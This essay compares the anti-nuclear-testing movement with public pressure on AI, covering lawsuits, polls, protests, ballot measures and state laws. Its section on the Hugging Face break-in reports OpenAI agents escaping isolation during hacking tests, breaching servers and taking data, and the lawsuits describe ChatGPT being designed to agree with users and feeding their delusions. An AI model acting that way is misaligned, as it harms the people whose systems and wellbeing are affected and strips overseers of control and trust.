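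Limits on testing itself came slowly. In 1974 President Nixon wanted something to sign at a Moscow summit, and the American and Soviet governments hurriedly agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons. This was a real restriction. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 American government document, both countries had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade. In a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, the Soviet Union accepted foreign observers on its territory for the first time, though only in certain cases. President Carter then tried for a comprehensive ban, but failed because relations with Moscow collapsed and because the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs resisted, as they had in 1963.

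A comprehensive test ban treaty was not signed until 1996, after the Cold War. President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the partial ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still calls it one of the most successful agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, because 188 states have signed it and open testing has almost stopped.

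| Country | Last atmospheric test | Last test of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1962 | 1990 |
| Britain | 1958 | 1991 |
| United States | 1962 | 1992 |
| France | 1974 | 1996 |
| China | 1980 | 1996 |
| India | None | 1998 |
| Pakistan | None | 1998 |
| North Korea | None | 2017 |

In October 2025 President Trump put this restraint in doubt by telling the Pentagon to begin nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. The president could have meant explosions or only missile flights, and later statements by other officials did not settle which. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up. Lederer (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states'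 refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026) reported that Russia also threatened to test, and that the United Nations warned a new explosion could start another arms race.

The argument since then has been about small underground explosions, as it was in 1959. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a bomb in June 2020, using the method Albert Latter had described to muffle the shock. China called the charge "entirely unfounded", and the seismic data are inconclusive. On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the United States was pressing China to let each side visit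 the other's nuclear sites. As of October 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear explosions.

### Why the protests faded

The American movement shrank within months of the Senate vote. The Student Peace Union, founded in Chicago in 1959, had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Boyer finds that magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. SANE survived, but disarmament and nuclear tests were item 9 on the agenda for its July 1966 board meeting, and the other items concerned Vietnam. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

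According to Boyer, the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The drop is better evidence about the general mood than about fallout, because the treaty did not make war impossible and the drop came after relations between Washington and Moscow had improved. Some people who would once have answered "war" may also have switched to "Vietnam" by 1965.

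Boyer offers five main reasons for the decline:

- Treaties and better relations made the danger seem smaller, and to some extent it was.
- Once the tests were underground, nuclear weapons became remote and abstract.
- Nuclear power stations gave atomic energy a more hopeful image.
- Nuclear strategy became a specialist subject, and its central theory was reassuring: neither side would attack if the other could always strike back.
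- The Vietnam War and the new student left drew activists away.

Some of these developments probably came too late to have caused the initial collapse. Nuclear power did not expand quickly until the mid-1960s, and the government publicized the theory of deterrence most heavily in 1967. The major escalation in Vietnam began in February 1965, nearly a year after the Student Peace Union broke up. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing in January 1964 that the public's acute concern had not lasted. The later developments better explain why the movement stayed small for so long.

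The student left is a partial exception, because some of its members had lost interest in the nuclear issue early. A disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin switched its focus to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963. Other student activists went to organise poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

Boyer's first two reasons fit the timing best, but they are hard to separate because the tests disappeared from view in the same year that relations with Moscow improved. Later protests suggest that both mattered. Opponents of the 1971 Amchitka test feared it could bring earthquakes, a tsunami and leaks to nearby coasts, and a small group in Vancouver, which became Greenpeace, chartered a boat to sail towards the island. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and a mass movement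 formed there within weeks. It forced the Soviet government to cancel most of that year's planned tests, and the site closed in 1991. In both cases people protested against underground tests once they saw a physical danger nearby.

The largest later movement was a campaign to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, which spread across the United States in the early 1980s. It had nothing to do with contamination; Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, attributes it to the fear of nuclear war during President Reagan's first term. A mass movement can therefore form without a visible harm, though the freeze campaign needed a period of acute tension instead.

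The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that people scarcely thought about nuclear missiles because they "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". People couldn't sense strontium-90 either, but laboratories kept finding it in milk, and newspapers could print a new figure each month. After 1963 those figures became good news, and there were no comparable readings for missiles.

Few Americans had given fallout as their reason for supporting a test ban, so losing the issue cannot have changed most people's views. The loss mattered much more to the active minority, whose best way to recruit parents and get into the newspapers had been to warn about contaminated milk. The treaty took that argument away but left the weapons in place, and by the mid-1980s the world's nuclear stockpile had roughly doubled, to about 70,000 warheads.

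## Which AI harms resemble fallout

Because fallout reached ordinary families and came from tests that governments could stop, campaigners could turn alarm about it into a practical demand. Four questions help to show whether an AI harm could have a similar effect:

1. Can anyone find the harm in ordinary people?
2. Can investigators trace it to its source, even if those responsible do not help?
3. Does it cross borders, so that a country cannot protect its people by acting alone?
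4. Does it come from the activity that a treaty would restrict? For AI, the draft treaties described earlier aim at the development of more capable frontier systems.

| Harm | In ordinary people? | Traceable? | Across borders? | From the activity a treaty would restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Yes | To nuclear tests, yes; to one country, seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Injuries that families blame on chatbots | Yes | To the product, yes; as the cause, disputed | Partly | Mostly no |
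| Sexual images made with AI | Yes | To AI, usually; to a developer, often not | Yes | Mostly no |
| Electricity bills and chip shortages | Yes, as higher prices | Only by estimate | Bills no, chips yes | Partly |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hardly | Yes, but through the company responsible | Potentially | Yes |
| Epidemic made with AI help | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Partly |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Yes, as lost services | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly |

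### Chatbots and their users

Dozens of people have sued OpenAI over deaths and mental illness that they blame on ChatGPT. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT guided him to suicide. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Governments have also sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer newsletter article, Florida became the first state to sue, in June 2026, and British Columbia followed in September over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge. On 14 October eight more American states filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with its users and win their trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and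 helped people plan violence. The states rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead buyers about a product's safety. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta over harm to children on social media, and courts there have awarded it $942 million.

In one respect the families have stronger evidence than the fallout campaigners had. A family can often read what a chatbot wrote to a son or daughter in the days before a death, whereas no parent could show that strontium had caused a particular child's leukaemia. The messages do not prove that the person would have lived without the chatbot. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the people who came to harm were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT.

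Statistics are unlikely to show whether chatbots cause or prevent suicides. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 60,000 of these users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few hundred deaths caused or prevented would be hard to detect in that total, much as cancers caused by fallout are hard to detect among all other cancers.

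The harm has appeared in many countries. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman allege the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. But most of the injured chose to use the product, although the victims of a shooting may never have used it. A government can also regulate or block a chatbot on its own territory, whereas India had no such control over American and Soviet fallout.

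OpenAI could also make its chatbot safer without slowing its frontier development. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of these protections did not work as intended. Fixing them would not require OpenAI to slow down either.

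The states are trying to connect the two. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the suits ask courts to restrict AI that can improve itself unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports. A judge hearing a consumer protection case would find it much easier to order age checks and warnings than to impose that restriction. It would probably be among the first demands the states dropped in a settlement.

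### Sexual images

Anyone with a few photographs of a person can now use AI to make convincing sexual pictures of them. In September 2023 more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that local boys had done this to them with an app. The girls, their parents and their classmates could all see the harm without laboratory tests.

A girl who never posed for a picture knows that someone faked it, but she usually can't tell which program they used. Many of these programs are small, free, old by the field's standards, and run on home computers. The police may well find the boy who made or shared the picture, and people then tend to blame him and give the developer less attention.

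The pictures and the apps cross borders easily, so one country's laws give limited protection. But governments do not need an arms control agreement to deal with the problem, because none expects to fall behind a rival by suppressing sexual pictures of schoolgirls.

Large developers have sometimes been responsible as well. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made sexual pictures of women and children with it. Even in that case, xAI could restrict image generation without training a less capable model. A halt to frontier development would not affect the older programs that people already have.

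### Electricity bills and scarce chips

The data centres that run AI need so much electricity that they can raise its price for everyone else. Households see the result in their monthly bills, much as newspaper readers in the 1950s saw new figures for strontium in milk. But the bill does not show how much of the increase is due to AI, because fuel prices, storms and repairs to old power lines also push bills up.

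Analysts estimate data centres' share of electricity costs by working out what those costs would have been without them. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available in future years. In July 2024 the auction price rose about ninefold. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the result without existing and expected data centres, and attributed about $9 billion of the nearly $15 billion total cost to them. The estimate depends partly on forecasts of data centres that companies may never build, but the share is still much larger and firmer than any that could be given for fallout's contribution to American cancers.

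Electricity prices are mostly regional, but AI companies and phone makers compete for memory chips on a world market, which makes phones more expensive in many countries. Higher phone prices annoy buyers, but few are likely to feel that someone has harmed them.

Data centres are more closely tied to frontier development than sexual images are. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so a treaty that capped that power would directly restrict the largest data centres. But much of their electricity goes to answering users' questions, and some goes to services unrelated to AI. A government can also respond to anger about electricity bills by making the companies pay for their own power stations. Like the move to underground tests, this would end the visible harm to households while development continued.

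### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and meant to keep them isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a computing service, and into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

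Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July and admitted this publicly a day later. The explanation came from the company responsible, whereas after Castle Bravo Japanese scientists could analyse the ash without American help.

Independent investigators then showed that the attack was larger than people had believed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents, but the METR team found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly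 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to pass a hacking test.

The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Still, they could do the work only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

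OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company. They told it to preserve its records and stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show the tests were safe.

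California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

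*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other material of little use. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and no court has yet decided the matter. Either way, its position resembles that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which held the best data on a danger it was helping to create. The Commission's critics could gather their own evidence by testing milk, but nobody outside OpenAI can independently count how often the company loses control of its agents.

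Of the present harms, the break-in is the most closely connected to frontier development. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use, so the incident could have happened even if the company had no customers. The attorneys general's letter resembles the old demand to halt nuclear tests, but a bomb test was a step in developing a weapon, whereas OpenAI ran these tests to learn how dangerous its models were. Stopping OpenAI's tests would not make the models less capable, and it could leave developers knowing less about them.

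The break-in had no victim like Aikichi Kuboyama, the fisherman who died after Castle Bravo. Most people have never used Hugging Face, and the break-in did not interrupt anything they depend on.

### An epidemic or an attack on infrastructure

Some people who want to halt frontier AI development have tried to predict which disasters would make governments act. They ask whether a disaster is likely, whether it would come early enough to leave time for a response, and whether people would find it shocking, sudden and unexpected. They also ask whether the public would blame it on AI and turn against AI development. Someone also needs to have a workable policy ready.

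An epidemic that someone started with AI help would be shocking. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and an epidemic would cross borders whatever governments did. But attributing it to AI would be much harder. Investigators would first have to show that someone had made the pathogen, and scientists still disagree about where the virus behind COVID-19 came from. They would then have to show that AI had made a real difference, which the pathogen itself might not reveal. The best evidence might be a developer's record of conversations, if the developer had kept it and was willing to release it. A model running on a private computer might leave no such record.

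Even proof of AI's role might not turn people against AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the laboratories could respond by claiming that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against epidemics. Many people would find this persuasive, especially if AI was by then helping to develop the vaccine.

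An attack on power, fuel or water supplies would also do poorly on this last test, though how much it shocked people would depend on how badly it disrupted daily life. In May 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and drivers queued for petrol. The 2015 hack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but the power came back within hours, and few people outside the security field remember it.

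Investigators are more likely to detect AI's role in such an attack than in an epidemic. An agent may work faster than any person could, and its developer may notice the misuse. But when attackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not clear at first whether they had used AI. If a hostile state carried out an attack during a crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that state, and governments might then want more AI for defence. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its model Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign, it argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence.

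More capable models would probably make both disasters more likely, so a treaty on frontier development could keep the danger from growing, although it would not remove models people have already downloaded.

Smaller incidents may get people used to the danger instead of alarming them. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore expects the public to hear a confused story about deaths that AI may have caused, and to worry less the next time. A comment on the essay adds that calling an incident a "warning shot" is an interpretation, and that some people will see only a minor bug. Responses to the Hugging Face break-in support this point, since OpenAI treats it as a warning to the whole world about capable AI agents, while Bonta treats it as one company's recklessness.

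*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Governments find it hard to justify strict rules against a danger nobody has seen. After a concrete incident, they would only have to respond to a failure that had already occurred, so pauses and compulsory oversight might become politically possible.

### When disasters led to agreements

Earlier disasters led to very different responses. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that governments are more likely to reach an international agreement under five conditions:

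- A trusted international body already exists that can bring them together and draft a text.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The damage crosses borders.
- Their political interests are compatible enough for cooperation.
- Someone has a workable solution ready.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left their homes, and American regulators tightened their rules. But very little radioactivity escaped, and no other country suffered damage. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own reactors but saw no need for a treaty.

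The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected it, and the Soviet government had to admit the accident. Within five months, states adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged. The conventions require states to report such accidents and to cooperate in emergencies, but do not restrict nuclear power.

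The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did restrict the harmful activity. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British researchers reported a hole over Antarctica. The UN's environment programme had already prepared a framework for negotiations, and the American producer DuPont came to support limits because it expected to sell substitutes. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of the restricted substances. But governments signed the protocol before scientists had published the measurements that settled what was causing the hole. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a clear cause matters, and the prospect of substitutes may have mattered more.

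After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) spent more than three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement of 2025. The United States did not take part in the final agreement, and the WHO cannot enforce it. Governments also left research that makes viruses more dangerous largely unrestricted, although the pandemic may have started with a laboratory accident. *Will there be warning shots?* cites this as evidence that even millions of deaths may not lead governments to take the obvious precaution.

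Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most, especially since several tend to occur together. Fallout is a fifth case. It crossed borders and plainly came from nuclear tests, yet the dispute over inspections delayed an agreement for years. Once Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, the negotiators could work from an already complete Western draft.

Having a policy ready can matter more than identifying the cause correctly. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of the 11 September 2001 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to remove its government. Similarly, politicians who already favoured restrictions on frontier AI might use a disaster caused by a much weaker system to justify them.

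### Whether leaders would act without a disaster

Some writers on AI risk doubt that governments need a disaster before they act. They argue that with most hazards, politicians could wait until the public forced them to act because their own lives were not at stake, but a superintelligent system that escaped human control could kill everyone, including heads of government. Leaders who understood this would treat it as seriously as a possible war. These writers also point out that concern about AI has grown quickly in 2026 without mass deaths, and that job losses could add to the pressure.

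Governments recognised the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but the American government responded by building the bomb. After the war, the American and Soviet governments both claimed to want nuclear disarmament, yet the Baruch Plan failed and both kept adding to their arsenals, even though their leaders would have been among the first targets in a war.

The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence for this view, because it frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into renewing the test ban talks even though no catastrophe had occurred. Neither man doubted what nuclear weapons could do, but today's leaders have no such shared understanding of superintelligence. A leader who believes it is dangerous may still speed up for fear that a rival will build it first.

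### Why the visible harms are a poor guide to the feared catastrophe

Fallout came from tests of the same weapons that would be used in a nuclear war, so a parent who wanted uncontaminated milk and a diplomat who feared a war could both ask for an end to testing.

People angry about today's AI harms have less reason to support restrictions on frontier development. A chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager can be dangerous without being especially capable, and the apps boys use to make fake nude images of their classmates don't need a frontier model. Parents can therefore demand age limits or a ban on such apps without taking a view on superintelligence.

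*Will there be warning shots?* gives a reason to expect this mismatch to last. A system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that left people time to stop it. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and the public might conclude that the solution is to punish those who misused it or build a smarter one.

This argument leaves little room for systems that are capable enough to escape human control but not to stay out of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been such systems. They acted together for days in ways no human had directed before OpenAI stopped them. The incident resembles the loss of control that researchers fear much more than a death linked to a chatbot does, but it gave ordinary people far less reason to feel personally threatened.

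The eight states are suing OpenAI over both kinds of harm, accusing it of endangering teenagers and creating rogue agents. The teenagers' deaths are more likely to move a jury, and a verdict about them would most naturally lead to safer chatbots.

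## How much public pressure AI has produced

The lawsuits against OpenAI are one of several forms of public pressure. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, voters have passed more than 30 local measures against data centres, and researchers have left leading companies and issued public warnings. But few people vote mainly on AI, and street protests against it have been far smaller than the marches against nuclear tests.

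### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. These figures come from a poll of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats (76 per cent) and most Republicans (54 per cent) thought AI was developing too fast.

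The share had been almost the same seven months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put warnings of human extinction in the news. Neither event seems to have changed the share much, but the polls are not strictly comparable because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16 per cent chose.

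Pew has also asked since 2021 whether AI makes people feel more concerned or more excited. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who are more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. More recently, the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 per cent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

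*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. When Pew offered a middle option, 37 per cent took it and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 55 per cent expected more harm than good.

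Many Americans also take the most extreme warnings seriously. In another Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be concerned about a danger they consider remote, so a Politico poll that asked how large the risk is was more informative. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 per cent called this outcome almost certain.

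Hardly anyone worries about this more than about the price of groceries, though people who believed it in earnest presumably would. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected two polls on the question in *Was this the AI election?* for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favours regulation. The table compares them with Gallup's long-running *Most Important Problem* series and Gallup's 1959 result for nuclear tests.

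| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Most important issue for your vote | Under 0.5% AI or data centres, 22% the economy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Most important problem facing the country | 3% AI |
| Gallup, 2026 | Most important problem facing the country | 1% computers and technology in general |
| Gallup, 1959 | Most important problem facing the country | 1–3% nuclear tests |

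By this measure, AI matters about as much to Americans now as nuclear tests did four years before the treaty. A small figure therefore does not prove that an issue cannot lead to political action. But in 1959 most Americans named war as the most urgent problem, and a test ban looked like a step away from war. AI is not tied to any comparable fear. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy. Politicians can connect AI to the economy through jobs and electricity bills, but that leads them towards policies on those issues and away from controlling very capable systems.

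The polls of the 1950s also give a reason to be careful with the 64 per cent. Support for a halt to nuclear testing depended on whether the question included the Soviet Union, and a question about whether AI is developing too fast mentions neither a rival nor a trade-off. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could choose both, so the poll did not make them trade one for the other.

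### Marchers, neighbours and dissenters

Two groups organise most protests against frontier AI. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful systems. StopAI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, went on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's headquarters, and others fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Newspapers covered these actions, but protests that year typically drew dozens of people.

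The surge of attention to AI risk in September 2026 did not immediately lead to large street protests. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety on 5 October, a photograph published with Ortutay and Sanders' article showed supporters of restrictions outside City Hall, described in the caption as a "small group". One photograph is not enough to judge the size of a movement, but for comparison, the Aldermaston marches of the early 1960s ended with crowds that organisers put at 100,000 or more.

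It is easier to get people to sign a petition than to march. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. More than 100,000 people signed. By comparison, the Japanese petition against hydrogen bombs collected 30 million signatures without the internet.

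Opposition to data centres is much larger and more local. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, had counted 142 groups in 24 American states by early 2025. Many members are residents who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills and may have no opinion on superintelligence. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent of respondents favoured a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent at $50.

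The experts who object come increasingly from inside the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI also fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

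On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, urged employees who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. Those who leave can no longer see what the companies are doing or argue against it from within. But Andrei Sakharov's failure to stop Soviet tests from inside the weapons programme gives some support to Bengio's advice.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl's and the psychologist Steven Pinker's. Linus Pauling's 1958 petition had about nine times as many, and its signers all asked for the same thing. The signers of the Anthropic statement range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who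 want AI to develop faster. They agree that Anthropic is inconsistent, but some of them would have it drop the warnings.

Protesters against nuclear tests faced an Atomic Energy Commission that told the public not to worry. The heads of the major AI companies, however, have themselves called for a slowdown and for federal legislation. President Trump dismissed the danger, describing the calls as part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. In a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60 per cent of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

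Warnings from the companies make the danger more credible, but they also mean protesters have no opponent who denies it. A company can agree that AI development should slow down and still continue until every other company slows down too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed pacing development but then seemed unwilling to do it alone. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so investors evidently did not expect public anger to stop the company from growing.

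### Which harm led to which result

Public pressure has already changed some laws and business plans. The table matches each change with the harm or fear that did most to cause it. Choosing the main cause is partly a matter of judgement.

| Harm or fear | Main results by early December 2026 | Do they restrain frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made with AI | EU ban on "nudification" apps | No |
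| Injuries blamed on chatbots | State lawsuits, a safer ChatGPT for teenagers | Not so far |
| Electricity bills and other local costs | More than 30 ballot measures against data centres | Indirectly, by limiting computing power |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | California's lawsuit, some delayed training runs at OpenAI | Briefly |
| Future catastrophe | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Very little |

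The European ban is the clearest response to a harm that ordinary people could see. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, along with AI-made images of child sexual abuse. European governments and legislators added the ban through an amendment that also gave companies more time to comply with other rules. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

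The three American state laws cover the most capable systems, but they mainly require information, and none of them limits what models a developer may train. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation are small for the companies it covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois law goes furthest, requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

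Visible harm does not explain these laws well. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The governor of Illinois signed a bill in July 2026, but legislators must have drafted it before the break-in. Researchers and advocacy groups worried about catastrophe had lobbied for such rules for years. Their success is evidence that a small, informed group can get modest legislation passed without a mass movement or a disaster.

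The disclosure laws may matter more as preparation, because a legal duty to report incidents would give the public some of the regular data that milk tests provided in the 1950s. Stronger proposals followed the break-in. Hashim and colleagues describe Californian plans from November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of a powerful House committee, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that escape control. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

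The biggest result of the November midterm elections concerned data centres. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict them, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. Technology shares fell on fears of such moratoria, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026).

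Moratoria on that scale would slow frontier development more than any AI law now in force. But the slowdown might be brief, since companies could look for sites in other states or abroad, or win residents over by paying for the extra electricity.

### What the midterms decided

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures, and the polls on voters' priorities fit his view better. The law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, all problems that families already face or expect.

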